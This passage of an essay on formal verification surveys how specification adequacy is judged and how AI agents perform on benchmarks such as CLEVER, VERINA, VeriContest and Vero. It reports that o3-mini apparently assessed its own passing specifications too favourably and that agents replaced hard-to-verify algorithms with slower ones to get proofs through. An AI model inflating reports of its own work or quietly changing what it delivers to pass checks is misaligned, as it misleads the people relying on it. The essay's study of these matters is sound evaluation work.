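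A practical obstacle is that most verifiers have their own specification language. Armborst, Lathouwers and Huisman write in *Joining Forces! Reusing Contracts for Deductive Verifiers through Automatic Translation* that these languages often look alike but differ in many subtle ways, which makes specifications very difficult to reuse. They propose translating specifications automatically. But Huisman and colleagues note that even tools that share JML, a common specification language for Java, differ in how they verify the same text.

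Even with a perfect translation, the specifications have to fit together. Suppose somebody ran the KeY team's server behind the SPARK team's web interface. The KeY proofs treat addresses as numbers, and the SPARK prototype has a verified table that turns addresses into numbers. The combination is safe only if the table never gives two addresses the same number, because otherwise the owner of one could publish keys for the other. With the simpler KeY version, the web interface would also have to reject the 1,025th user. Someone has to find such conditions, state them in both tools and prove them.

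Two specifications can also contradict each other. If one requires the server to accept every pending code and the other requires it to refuse codes older than an hour, no server can satisfy both for a pending code that old. A proof that assumes both would be vacuous for such codes.

The Casino meetings revealed a deeper problem, which is that ordinary contracts do not work for proving that something good eventually happens. An ordinary contract describes everything a function *may* do, often including more than it really does. This is enough to prove that nothing bad happens, because if all the permitted outcomes are harmless, the real ones are too. But a contract for a payment might allow either that the player receives the money or that the blockchain cancels the call. It follows that no money disappears, but not that the player is ever paid. To prove that, a tool like Uppaal would need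 a description of what the function is certain to be able to do, which one participant suggested calling a "co-contract".

For memcached, Ernst and Weigl planned a common specification from the start to avoid these problems. It would describe each operation as a relation between its inputs, its outputs and the server's state before and after, using only basic logic and structures such as sets, maps and sequences. Teams could then translate it into their own tools with little room for misunderstanding. *The VerifyThis Collaborative Long-Term Challenge Series* (Ahrendt, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) also emphasises that groups should share specifications and proofs as well as ideas.

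A common specification would make proofs easier to combine, but every team would inherit its mistakes. The Casino equation could reveal the unpaid prize because another group had written it separately, for a different tool.

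## Can a machine score the specification?

The judges at VerifyThis read a few dozen solutions a year. Researchers who test AI models need scores for hundreds of specifications at a time and have tried several ways to get them without human judges.

We can think of a specification as a set of pairs, each containing an input and an output the specification allows for it. The user's intent also defines a set, at least in principle, which contains the pairs the user would accept.

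```
too weak:    the specification allows a pair that the user would reject
too strong:  the specification forbids a pair that the user would accept
adequate:    the two sets are the same
```

For example, the sorting specification that requires only ascending order allows [2, 1] → [0, 0]. Some specifications both allow wrong results and forbid correct ones. One that requires only that each element be strictly smaller than the next allows [2, 2, 1] → [0, 1, 2] and forbids the correct [2, 2, 1] → [1, 2, 2].

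A program may do anything with an input that violates the precondition, so the set contains that input paired with every possible output. Excluding more inputs therefore weakens the specification, and a precondition that is never true allows any behavior.

Only the user knows the intended set. Every automatic method therefore compares the specification with something else that stands in for it.

### Proving equivalence to a hidden reference

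The most demanding method is to prove that a specification means the same as an expert's. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adapts 161 programming problems and provides a reference specification for each in Lean. The AI model writes its own specification from only the ordinary-language description, then has to prove it equivalent to the reference, and Lean checks the proof. In a second stage, the model writes a program and proves that it meets the reference.

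An equivalence proof covers all inputs and rules out both kinds of error, but the result is all or nothing. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, had already objected to such scores because a specification that allows everything gets the same failing score as one that misses a single detail.

In CLEVER's original evaluation, no system got more than three of the 161 specifications accepted. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) repeated the test with newer AI agents, the best of which was Claude Code with Opus 4.6. One instance of the agent wrote the specification. A fresh instance then saw the reference and tried to prove the two specifications equivalent. If it did not manage this, it had to report whether it had simply failed, whether one of the specifications contradicted the description, or whether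 both were defensible readings.

Sosso and colleagues counted a specification as accepted if the agent proved the equivalence. They counted it as valid if it was accepted, if the agent considered it a defensible reading, or if the agent found a mistake only in the reference. The results for Claude were:

| | All 161 problems | The 80 problems with a sound reference |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 159 (98.8%) | 78 (97.5%) |
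| Accepted | 67 (41.6%) | 65 (81.3%) |

The abstract of the paper's first version, *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, gives the 98.8% and the 81.3% in the same sentence, but they have different denominators, so the difference between them means little. On the 80 problems where it was fair to require a match, CLEVER's scoring missed 13 of the 78 for which Claude had a valid specification. On all 161 problems, it missed more than half.

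The table also counts a problem as a success if any of Claude's attempts succeeded. Claude wrote up to six specifications for a problem over three runs. In the two runs that covered every problem, it wrote one specification per problem, of which 147 were valid in one run and 157 in the other.

Claude itself judged validity, so the 98.8% is its assessment of its own work. Sosso and colleagues, who could see that assessment, inspected Claude's outputs and found its arguments reliable. The CLEVER team later reviewed the complaints about CLEVER's references and accepted all of them, but this review did not cover the specifications Claude had written.

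### Errors in the references

Only 80 problems were left for the second column because 80 other references contained errors, and one more problem relied on a faulty helper definition. Problem 72 shows how easily this happens. The program gets a list and a number w, and should return "true" exactly when the list is a palindrome (the same forwards and backwards) and its sum is at most w. The reference has four conditions:

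```
if the result is true, the list is a palindrome
if the result is true, the sum is at most w
if the list is not a palindrome, the result is false
if the sum is more than w, the result is false
```

The last two conditions are logically the same as the first two. Nothing requires the result to be true, so a program that always returns "false" satisfies the reference specification. Thakur and colleagues present it as a model of good practice. They contrast it with a correct one-line version, "the result is true if and only if the list is a palindrome and its sum is at most w", which they avoided because an AI model could copy it straight into its program.

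In 48 of the 80 flawed references, the mistake came from the way Lean works, such as missing parentheses that changed the meaning (12 problems). In 21, the task was misstated. One reference requires a program to decrypt a text instead of encrypting it, and another requires the smallest prime instead of the largest. People had spent an average of 25 minutes writing each reference and 15 minutes reviewing it. *WybeCoder* (2026) also corrected several of CLEVER's specifications when translating them for the verifier Velvet.

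A wrong reference usually causes the scoring to reject good specifications, but it can also let bad ones through. In three runs, an agent made the same mistake as the reference and passed.

Even with a sound reference, a valid specification can fail because it follows a different reading of the problem description, as happened on 13 problems. Problem 32 asks for a root of a polynomial, a number at which the polynomial equals zero. The description does not mention rounding, so every agent required an exact root, whereas the reference allows a small error. The reference allows this error because the program must return a fraction, and some of the polynomials, such as x³ + 2, have no root that is a fraction. But an agent that saw only the description could not have guessed how large an error the reference would allow.

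Sosso and colleagues tried to close this gap by giving Claude guidelines for writing specifications. The number of valid specifications rose from 147 to 157, but the number of accepted ones fell from 59 to 56. They then asked Claude to write down every admissible reading of the 105 problems still open. Only 15 of the resulting 290 specifications matched a reference.

There is also a logical loophole. In simplified form, CLEVER asks for a proof of this statement:

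```
for every program f:
    f meets specification A on all inputs
    if and only if
    f meets specification B on all inputs
```

Suppose specification A requires ascending order and specification B requires descending order, but both contain a mistake that makes them impossible to satisfy for the empty list. No program then meets either specification, so "a program meets A if and only if it meets B" is true for every program, and A counts as equivalent to B. Claude proved two such vacuous equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring a program that provably meets each of them.

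Equivalence proofs are also hard to find. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats a failed search as inconclusive because the specifications may still be equivalent. The paper also calculates simpler scores for how closely a specification's text resembles the reference. One counts shared names and operators, but the software that extracts them skips ≤ and ≥, so two specifications get a perfect score even if their only difference is that one asks for ascending order and the other for descending. Another score compares the structure of the formulas, but often could not be computed. When Nair and colleagues compared four AI setups on only the 32 of 189 problems where this score could be computed for all four, the setup that had been second fell to last.

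### Testing with example inputs and outputs

The usual alternative to a proof is to test on examples whether the specification accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) provides 189 problems with a median of 5 right and 12 wrong examples each. Its software first tries to prove how a generated specification relates to a reference. According to Sosso and colleagues, this attempt is rarely conclusive, so the score mostly depends on the examples.

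In one problem, the program has to remove the element at position k from an array. For [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and k = 2, the right output is [1, 2, 4, 5]. There are three wrong outputs to go with it:

| Output | What is wrong | Would a specification of the length alone reject it? |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 4] | One element too few | Yes |
| [2, 2, 4, 5] | An element before position k has changed | No |
| [1, 2, 4, 4] | An element after position k is wrong | No |

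The examples also test preconditions. The correct one is that k is smaller than the length of the array. If a model writes "k < length − 1", the valid example with k = 4 exposes the mistake. The specification is too weak, because a program would not have to handle the last position. If the model writes "k < length + 1", the specification is too strong, since a program would have to remove an element at position 5, where there is none. (Papers use the word "sound" in opposite ways here. Ye and colleagues call a specification sound if it is not too weak, and Lahiri if it is not too strong.)

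A failed example proves that the specification disagrees with the reference. If all the examples pass, the software reports only that the specification "might" be right.

VERINA's separate test of the precondition matters. Nair and colleagues constructed a specification with a perfect postcondition and a precondition that rejects every input the program has to handle. The postcondition accepted all the right outputs and rejected all the wrong ones, so a score based on it alone would be 100%. Yet a program could do anything on the inputs it has to handle and still meet the specification. They built this case by hand, so it does not show how often AI models make the mistake.

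Lahiri developed a way to test specifications without any reference. He used a collection of 153 Dafny specifications, most of them by GPT-4, which other researchers had labelled as wrong, weak or strong. Many such specifications contain phrases like "for every number" and cannot simply be run. Lahiri therefore wrote a script that turns each example into a tiny Dafny program. The program sets the inputs and the output to the given values, and Dafny tries to prove the postcondition for them. If this works for all the right outputs, the script alters each output in up to five ways and calculates:

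```
score = altered outputs rejected / altered outputs tried
```

One task is to find the elements that two arrays share. For [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the answer is [4, 5]. GPT-4's specification requires every element of the result to be in both arrays and forbids repetitions. It does not require the result to contain all the shared elements, so it accepts the wrong answers [4] and [5]. It rejected the other three of the five altered outputs and so scored 3/5, or 0.6. The people who labelled the collection had called this specification strong.

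The score depends partly on luck, because the script alters arrays at random by dropping or inserting an element. The score would have been 0.8 if the script had tried only one of the outputs [4] and [5], and 1.0 if it had tried neither.

Lahiri's script could process 64 of the 153 specifications. With a few exceptions, those labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below it. Some of the exceptions were mislabelled. Besides the specification for shared elements, Lahiri found at least two others labelled strong that were too weak. In three other cases, good specifications failed because the examples were wrong. In one, somebody had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125.

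The script counts an output as rejected when Dafny fails to prove that it is allowed, which is a mistake if Dafny has simply missed a proof. Lahiri considers such a miss unlikely, because Dafny has just proved nearly the same statement for the right output.

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri adds that altered outputs should resemble mistakes that people and AI systems really make. Random changes may not do this.

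*Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (Swamy and Lahiri, 2026) used related small tests to find and automatically fix gaps in the specifications of AutoCLRS, AI agents' formalisation of an algorithms textbook.

### Mutants

A wrong program is a more natural source of wrong outputs. In mutation testing, software makes many copies of a correct program, each with a small error, and checks how many of these mutants the specification rejects. In 2012, Huisman and colleagues suggested that contest judges could do this with a team's own tool.

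The following program sorts an array of length n:

```
for i := 0 to n-1:
    for j := i+1 to n-1:
        if a[j] < a[i]: swap a[i] and a[j]
```

The table shows five mutants and their outputs for [3, 1, 2]. The weak specification requires only ascending order. The repaired one also requires the output to be a permutation of the input.

| Change to the program | Output | Weak specification | Repaired specification |
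|---|---|---|---|
| ">" instead of "<" | [3, 2, 1] | rejects | rejects |
| j starts at i+2 | [2, 1, 3] | rejects | rejects |
| Copy a[j] to a[i] instead of swapping | [1, 1, 2] | accepts | rejects |
| Copy a[i] to a[j] instead of swapping | [3, 3, 3] | accepts | rejects |
| "≤" instead of "<" | [1, 2, 3] | accepts | accepts |

The last mutant sometimes swaps equal numbers but still sorts every array correctly, so a good specification has to accept it. The weak specification rejects two of the four wrong mutants and scores 50%, while the repaired one scores 100%.

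The two mutants that the weak specification accepts would also pass with any other array, because their output is always in ascending order. The first replaces each element with the smallest one from that position onward, and the second with the largest one up to that position. A verifier would accept both programs, even with the loop invariants that prove the original program's output is in order.

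If nobody notices that the last mutant is harmless, the scores drop to 40% and 80%, and the repaired specification seems to have a gap. No algorithm can recognise harmless mutants in every case. The score also depends on which mutants are chosen. Adding a mutant that stops its inner loop one element early and outputs [1, 3, 2] raises the weak specification's score from 50% to 60%.

A specification can score 100% and still be inadequate. The repaired specification is still too weak for users who need a stable sort, and no mutant can reveal this if the tests use plain numbers. A specification that forbids every output also scores 100%, so mutants are useful only together with examples of correct outputs.

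If judges run the mutants through a verifier instead of testing their outputs, acceptance is more informative than rejection. When the verifier accepts a mutant, the changed program still satisfies the specification, but a rejection may only mean that the old loop invariants no longer fit. Fonseca and colleagues altered IronFleet, and the verifier still accepted it.

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) used mutants on a much larger scale. The benchmark has 1,006 problems from programming contests, with specifications for Verus, a verifier for Rust. An AI agent wrote most of the specifications, and human experts reviewed them. For each problem, an AI model wrote five plausible but flawed programs, and a mutation tool made altered versions of the correct program. When these programs did not give enough wrong outputs, the team altered correct outputs directly. The median problem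 has 2,610 wrong outputs.

Xie and colleagues turned 85% of the postconditions into programs that test outputs automatically and reviewed the rest by hand. They found 60 postconditions that were too weak, about 6% of the benchmark, although experts had already looked for such gaps. In one problem, the program has to return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted array, or [−1, −1] if the number is not there. The postcondition allowed positions below −1, so it accepted [−9, −8].

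This is good evidence that mutants find mistakes reviewers miss. But the examples of right and wrong outputs all came from programs the contest websites had accepted, and Xie and colleagues relied on the websites' hidden tests to know that those programs were correct.

### Checking for consistency

Another approach checks whether the description, the program and the specification agree. Xie and colleagues describe Clover, an earlier system for Dafny, as an example that compares code, specifications and proofs. The hope is that separate mistakes will rarely match, so a disagreement points to an error in one of them.

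However, a program and its specification may share the same mistake. The GPT-4 specifications that Lahiri examined had already passed a consistency check, because the collection kept only those that a generated program provably met. When asked to remove duplicates, GPT-4 kept one copy of each repeated number when it should have kept none. Its program and specification agreed, so the consistency check missed the misreading, but examples of correct outputs exposed it.

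The CLEVER audit suggests how much a check of this kind can miss. For each of the 81 problems with a flawed reference or helper, Claude tried to write a program and prove that it met the reference. It noticed a problem with the specification in 44 cases, but in 34 others it proved that its program met the flawed specification. This happened more often when the mistake made the specification weaker (13 of 17 cases) than with other mistakes (21 of 64), presumably because a weaker specification is easier to satisfy. Still, when Claude wrote programs for its own specifications, it sometimes found errors in them that the comparison with the reference had missed.

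### AI models as judges

An AI model can also read the description and the specification and judge them as a human would. The most useful measurement of this so far is probably in the CLEVER audit. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 went through the same tasks as Claude, and Sosso and colleagues counted how often each found the reference at fault.

| Model | Flawed problems flagged (of 81) | Sound problems flagged (of 80) |
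|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 62 | 1 |
| At least one of the two | 77 | 8 |

This is impressive because people had written and reviewed these references without noticing the errors. By comparison, Sosso and colleagues cite a study that tested CLEVER's specifications on generated inputs and found 18 of them defective. The models may have seen CLEVER during training, but that would not explain why they disagreed with its references. OpenAI says GPT-5.1's knowledge ends in September 2024, before CLEVER became public. In a small sample, GPT-5.1 also flagged seven of nine flawed problems and none of seven sound ones.

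The figures do not quite measure agreement with human experts. The list of flawed problems comes from Claude's runs, and the CLEVER team confirmed it after reading Claude's arguments, without judging the specifications independently. The team reviewed only Claude's complaints, so a flawed reference that Claude overlooked would still count as sound. The models also did much more than read, since each had three attempts at a problem, two at proving an equivalence and one at verifying a program.

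The models agreed less on whether a difference was a mistake. Claude had found two defensible readings for five of the eight sound problems that GPT-5.4 flagged. Of the 13 problems that Claude put in this category, only eight got the same verdict from all three models in at least one run. An AI judge can often support a claim that a specification is wrong with a counterexample that people can check in a minute, such as the program for problem 72 that always returns "false". A counterexample can't settle whether a reading is reasonable.

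Stanford's *VeriBench* compares an AI judge's scores with those of human raters. An AI agent must write a Lean version of a Python program, with theorems about it. The judge then estimates how much of a human-approved set of theorems the agent has covered. Human raters scored some of the files using the same guidelines. In a separate check, GPT-5.3-Codex's scores had a correlation of about 0.61 with theirs, and the rank correlation was weaker.

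A correlation of 0.61 means the model's scores account for about 37% of the variation in the human scores. That may be enough to compare the averages of large groups, but it is too little to judge a single specification. Correlation also ignores constant differences, so a judge that gives every specification ten points too many can still reach 1.0. Stanford does not present 0.61 as the accuracy of the judge that produced the benchmark's published scores.

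Scores depend heavily on how the judge counts. On VeriBench, Codex with GPT-5.4 covered only 10% of the required theorems, although all its files compiled. In the CLEVER audit, the same model wrote a valid specification for 93% of the problems in at least one of two runs. The tasks are different, and VeriBench requires several theorems about each program. But the audit also gives full credit for any defensible reading of the problem, while VeriBench credits only what is in the reference.

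### What somebody has to accept first

All these methods need something that a person has already accepted as right. An equivalence proof needs a reference, and a test needs examples. Mutation testing needs a correct program to mutate and a decision about which mutants are harmless. A consistency check works only if at least one of the things it compares is right, and an AI judge needs a record of good judgments, which depends on human labels.

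This can still save a lot of work. One reference or set of examples can serve for thousands of submissions, and examples are easier to judge than formulas. Lahiri describes a system called TiCoder that asks users to judge examples. It generates several programs for a request, finds inputs on which they differ, and asks the user about those inputs. If the request is to find the shared elements of two lists, TiCoder may ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A user who answers "no" has ruled out repetitions without reading a specification. In one study, 15 professional developers correctly evaluated 40% of AI-written programs without TiCoder and 84% with it. The study was small and used benchmark problems, and an answer can settle only the cases the user was asked about.

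VerifyThis would be harder to score in this way than the AI benchmarks. CLEVER and VERINA prescribe the inputs and outputs of every function, so the same reference or example fits every answer. At VerifyThis, teams choose their own data structures and tools, so someone would have to translate each example into each team's notation and check the translation. That would probably be manageable for a few examples per problem, and a single example would have exposed the wrong programs of 2019. Proving equivalence to a common reference would take much more work, because the organisers would have to connect every team's definitions to their own, often across different proof checkers.

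## How well do AI systems do on these challenges?

VerifyThisBench, which Deng and colleagues published in May 2025, turned the onsite problems from 2011 to 2024 into a test for AI models. The verification tools accepted fewer than 10% of the answers from the best of the nine models tested. By late 2026, AI agents could write the proofs for entire software projects. It is less clear how well they write specifications, because most newer tests supply the specification.

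### VerifyThisBench

The 41 challenges contain 154 tasks, each of which asks for code or a proof. The models attempted every task in each of seven tools, which makes 1,078 answers per model. They received the task in ordinary language and had to write the specification, the program and whatever the proof needed. If the tool reported an error, the model received the message and could try again, up to four times. The tool had one minute to check each answer.

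OpenAI's o3-mini did best, with 3.62% of its answers passing on the first try and 9.37% after feedback. Most of the failed answers did not even compile. Only about a quarter of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers compiled on the first try, and that was one of the highest rates among the models.

Results also depended heavily on the tool. Of o3-mini's 101 passing answers, 72 were for CBMC, which checks C programs, or Verus, which checks Rust, and none were for VeriFast. Deng and colleagues suggest that CBMC and Verus were easier because their input looks much like ordinary C and Rust. CBMC usually checks a program's runs only up to a fixed length, so passing it can prove less than passing Dafny.

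These percentages are not comparable with the completion rates of human teams, because each task is only one step of a challenge, the models had to use all seven tools instead of choosing one, and no judge read their answers.

### Why the pass rate is an upper bound

An answer passed if the tool checked it within a minute and reported no error. The tool had no information about the task, so an answer could pass with a specification that was too weak, or even with no postcondition. The pass rate therefore includes every adequate answer that the tool could check in time, plus an unknown number of inadequate ones. Deng and colleagues call it an "optimistic upper bound".

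To get an idea of the difference, they asked each model whether the specifications in its passing answers matched the task. Averaged over the nine models, the answer was yes for 43% of them. The last column of this table multiplies the two rates for five of the models:

| Model | Passed after feedback | Passing specifications the model considered adequate | Passed and considered adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
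| o3-mini | 9.4% | 82% | 7.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.0% | 45% | 3.6% |
| o4-mini | 8.0% | 36% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.3 | 7.9% | 16% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o | 6.2% | 28% | 1.8% |

The models used different standards. For Verus, GPT-4o approved none of its 20 passing specifications and Llama approved one of 27, while o3-mini approved 31 of 33.

Deng and colleagues inspected some of the passing answers by hand. Most models, though not o3-mini, seemed to have assessed themselves honestly. They also found no case of a model rejecting an adequate specification. If this holds for the answers they did not inspect, the last column is an upper bound too. The best result with a believable self-assessment is then Claude's 3.6%.

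Deng and colleagues also ran an easier version of the test, in which they removed one part of a past VerifyThis team's solution and asked the models to restore it. After feedback, the models passed 9.5% of the tasks when the specification was missing, 9.3% when the program and its proof were missing, and 6.3% when only loop invariants and similar hints were missing. Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that models are best at working out what a program is supposed to do. But the tools can accept a bad postcondition but not a bad invariant, and that alone might explain the difference.

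### Proving what people have specified

The models tested in VerifyThisBench are now several generations old, and they had only five attempts at each task. An AI agent can run the proof checker as often as its budget allows, look things up in other files and break a long proof into lemmas, smaller facts that it proves first. Nobody seems to have published results for such agents on the VerifyThis problems, and an agent might remember some of the many public solutions. But several other tests show how much better agents have become at proving.

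*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes EasyProver, a system in which agents split up a proof and work on the parts separately. With a general-purpose model and no extra training, it resolved all 189 problems in VERINA and 597 of 600 tasks in NTP4VC, a collection of verification conditions. A task also counts as resolved if the system refutes the statement it was supposed to prove. If the statement is that a program meets its specification, refuting it means the program or the specification is wrong.

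Agents can also handle proofs that used to require specialists. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that a system called Aria proved all the lemmas in Iris, a Rocq library for verifying concurrent programs. The agent worked on one lemma at a time without human help. Aria's software rejected any attempt that left out a lemma or used Rocq's command for accepting a claim without proof. The published Iris proofs may have been in the agent's training data. The agent also received the exact statement of each lemma, whereas a team facing a concurrent challenge at VerifyThis has to write those statements itself.

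The most detailed results on larger programs come from Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*. They translated parts of 43 existing software projects into Lean, including smart contracts, distributed systems and widely used Python libraries. Altogether, the projects contain 743 functions and 2,705 specifications, each stating one requirement. In one of them, which manages bank accounts, a specification reads roughly as follows:

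```
if the account does not exist yet,
then its balance after createAccount is 0
```

In the main version of the test, the agent has to write all of a project's functions and prove that they meet its specifications. In the other version, it gets the functions and writes only the proofs. It has 90 minutes for each project, the same time a VerifyThis team gets for one short algorithm. A project counts as solved only if the agent proves every specification.

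| Agent | Solved, program and proofs | Solved, proofs only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, very high effort | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, default effort | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

GPT-5.5 had solved 25 of its 27 projects after 45 minutes, so more time would probably not have helped it much. The two Claude agents were still writing proofs when time ran out, so their scores partly reflect the time limit.

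At very high effort, GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications. Nine of the 16 projects it left unsolved still had more than ten unproved specifications, often because they all depended on an invariant the agent had not found. The other agents proved 84% of the specifications that needed no lemmas, but only 51% of those that needed a chain of four or more. Agents did worst on specifications that require the output to cover all the relevant inputs, failing to prove 47% of them.

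*SeVerus* (November 2026) tests newer models on existing Rust projects by removing more and more of the proof. Agents using Sol and Luna rebuilt the entire proof in three small projects. In a larger one, TLA-RS, they proved about 160 of 180 lemmas, but in NRKernel, Sol proved only 47 of 153 and Luna 42. In Anvil, which has 655 lemmas, they succeeded only when almost the whole proof was left in place. These counts are lower bounds because the test covers only a sample of the possible tasks. Nearly all of Sol's failures reached the five-dollar spending limit, so a larger budget might have helped.

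### What a supplied specification leaves open

In Vero, people had judged the specifications before the agents being tested started. For the 30 Python projects, Ye and colleagues reviewed specifications that AI agents had drafted from the documentation and tests. For the other 13 projects, they translated existing formal specifications.

The bank account example shows why this review matters. A program that deletes everyone else's account whenever it creates a new one would meet the specification above. Ye and colleagues therefore made sure that several specifications constrain each function, so that one can rule out errors that another allows.

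Ye and colleagues also let agents report errors in the benchmark, but only with a proof. An agent could prove that no program can meet a specification, that several specifications contradict each other, or that a supplied function violates its specification. These reports exposed several mistakes that the human reviewers had missed. However, the check catches only errors that make the task impossible, so it misses specifications that are too weak. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot ensure that the specifications are correct or complete.

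Some of the successful solutions may also differ from what the software's users want. In five cases, an agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler but less efficient one. With the simpler algorithms, the agents proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when they had to use the originals. The new programs gave correct results, and the specifications did not mention speed, but a user who chose the original library because it was fast could reasonably object.

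### Writing the specification as well

Xie and colleagues used VeriContest, their collection of 1,006 programming-contest problems, to test models on all three parts of the work. Each model had one attempt at each task and could not use tools.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the program from the description | 97.5% | 95.4% | 94.1% |
| Write the specification from the description | 57.2% | 27.2% | 22.6% |
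| Prove a given program against a given specification | 13.8% | 12.5% | 12.9% |
| Do all three from the description | 6.8% | 3.6% | 3.7% |

They scored the specifications against references. For preconditions, another AI model had to prove in Verus that the two were equivalent. For postconditions, they used their examples of right and wrong outputs. If one of these methods failed, people compared the specifications by hand. The 57% is therefore much better evidence than a pass in VerifyThisBench, although it is still limited by the references and examples.

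Models that programmed well did not always write good specifications. GPT-5.4 mini wrote correct programs for 84% of the problems but wrote matching specifications for only 8%.

Proof scores are low largely because the models get only one attempt. On a sample of 200 problems, Xie and colleagues let GPT-5.5 see Verus's error messages and repair its proofs. After ten rounds, it had proved 48.5% of the programs correct. In ten separate attempts without the messages, it proved only 20.5%.

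The way Xie and colleagues built VeriContest supports the same conclusion. They wrote solutions to 91 of the problems by hand and had an agent running an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, work on the other 915. The agent wrote specifications, programs and proofs, using worked examples and published solutions. If it could not finish a proof within 20 minutes, an expert stepped in, and if that failed too, they dropped the problem. Even with this help, the older model evidently did a lot of work that a newer one could not do in a single attempt without tools.

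Error messages don't reveal requirements missing from a specification. An agent can look for them by rereading the description or trying its specification on examples, which may be enough for simple problems. In the re-evaluation of CLEVER, agents wrote valid specifications for almost every problem, according to Claude's own assessment. So the 57% probably understates what an agent with tools could do on VeriContest, but measuring the difference would require another test with a careful check of the specifications.

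### When agents write everything

Researchers at Microsoft have gone furthest in letting agents do all the work. Swamy (2026), in *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents*, describes how agents using Claude Opus 4.6 produced AutoCLRS, the collection of verified textbook algorithms mentioned earlier. He began with a one-line prompt to pick some algorithms from the book and prove them correct. About a month later, the agents had written more than 100,000 lines covering 52 algorithms and data structures, and Swamy had written none of the lines himself. Many of these algorithms are about the size of a VerifyThis challenge.

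The agent produced the first 10,000 lines very quickly, and Swamy then had to work out what it had proved. He estimates that people would need to review about 5,000 lines of specification, roughly 5% of the total. That is far less than all the proofs, but reviewing each specification also requires understanding the algorithm.

The specification for Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest paths from one point in a network to all others, is a good example. The postcondition requires each computed distance to equal the value of a function called *sp_dist*. The agent wrote this function too, so a reviewer first has to find out whether it really gives the shortest distance. The agent helped by proving three facts about it:

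1. No path is shorter than the distance it gives.
2. A path of that length exists.
3. If it gives the value that stands for "infinite", the point cannot be reached.

The reviewer must also read the definitions these facts use, such as the length of a path. In the end, Swamy was satisfied with most of this specification but found parts of it ugly.

Swamy says the specifications vary greatly in quality. Kruskal's algorithm is supposed to find the set of connections with the lowest total weight that links all the points in a network. His catalogue lists only "forest of graph" as what the agent proved about it. A forest is any set of connections without loops, including the empty set, so if the entry is complete, a program that returns no connections would meet the specification. An AI review produced this catalogue, and Swamy warns readers not to rely on it too much.

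The first proofs also did not show that the programs terminate, because Pulse, the verification language the agents used, could not prove this for loops. One of Swamy's colleagues added support for this to Pulse, and after seeing a few examples, the agent used it for nearly all the loops.

Even a strong specification may leave out something the user asked for. Swamy points out that a procedure named Quicksort might actually use insertion sort, a slower method, and still produce a sorted permutation of its input. A textbook's readers would care about this, just as a library's users might care about the slower algorithms in Vero.

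*Proofs Promptly* (Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues, 2026) reports similar work with agents that wrote verified data structures, moved old proofs to new frameworks, and translated unverified code into a formal language. Human experts described the problems, reviewed the agents' specifications, and occasionally supplied an important invariant. For the translated code, the agents also had to infer the specification from the program. If the program has a bug, an agent could mistake it for intended behaviour and prove that the translation has it too.

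According to Ioannidis and colleagues, three experts using AI agents completed in two weeks (six person-weeks) what would have taken about half a year by hand. The agents made the work about four times faster if the half year refers to one person, and about thirteen times faster if it refers to the whole group. The experts estimated the half year themselves, without a second group working by hand for comparison, and they call their account anecdotal.

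The programs are also getting bigger. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, a chapter in the tutorial for F*, the proof checker that AutoCLRS uses, mentions two agent-built programs of more than 100,000 lines each. One is a garbage collector, which frees memory a program no longer needs, for the programming language OCaml. It can replace OCaml's original collector and has worked with the OCaml compiler in tests. The other implements TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures most web connections, and can exchange data with the widely used OpenSSL. These tests provide some evidence that does not depend on the agents' specifications, much as OpenSSH did for Philipp's agent-written SSH program. The chapter warns that agents can produce far more than people can review, and that someone still has to check that they proved what was intended.

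These researchers' experience suggests that agents can now do most of the work of solving VerifyThis-sized challenges, at least for sequential algorithms. The specifications the agents write range from careful to nearly empty, and the evidence comes mainly from the people who built the systems. Nobody has yet had independent judges read a large sample of agent-written specifications for such problems.

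### AI at VerifyThis 2026

The 2026 competition could have been a step in that direction, since its judges read everyone's specifications. The VerifyThis rules required teams to name any AI tools they had used. Nicolas Klose's entry, NaginAI, won the AI prize, but the VerifyThis awards list does not describe what it did or how much of it an AI system produced. The prize therefore does not show how an agent would have done on its own against the other 23 teams.

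It is also unclear whether AI contributed to the solutions that won the main prize. Neither the list of awards nor the announcement by LMF, the winners' laboratory, mentions AI. The solutions should make this clear, because the rules required the team to state in them which AI tools it used, if any.

The organisers do not seem to have published how the judges dealt with specifications written by AI. In the call for participation, Ayoun listed the usual three criteria for all solutions, with no separate standard for those that involved AI. Under the rule, teams only had to name the tools. A team that had used AI just to finish a proof could therefore make the same declaration as one that had used it to write the entire specification, and the judges would have had to ask about the difference in the interview.

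## Which parts of the judging cannot be automated, and which only have not been?

However good AI agents become at writing proofs, somebody still has to decide whether they proved the right thing. According to an argument from the 1970s, no proof can settle this. The argument is correct, but it applies to only some of what the judges at VerifyThis do, and even there it does not rule out a role for machines.

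### Why adequacy has no proof

The argument has four steps:

1. A program and a specification are both formal texts. The rules of their languages fix what they mean, so "this program meets this specification" is a mathematical claim, and it may have a proof.
2. The intent is not a formal text. People have expressed it in ordinary language or not at all.
3. A formal proof can contain only formal statements. Before anyone can prove something about the intent, somebody has to write a formal version of it.
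4. A proof can then compare the specification with this formal version. But whether the formal version matches the intent is the original question again.

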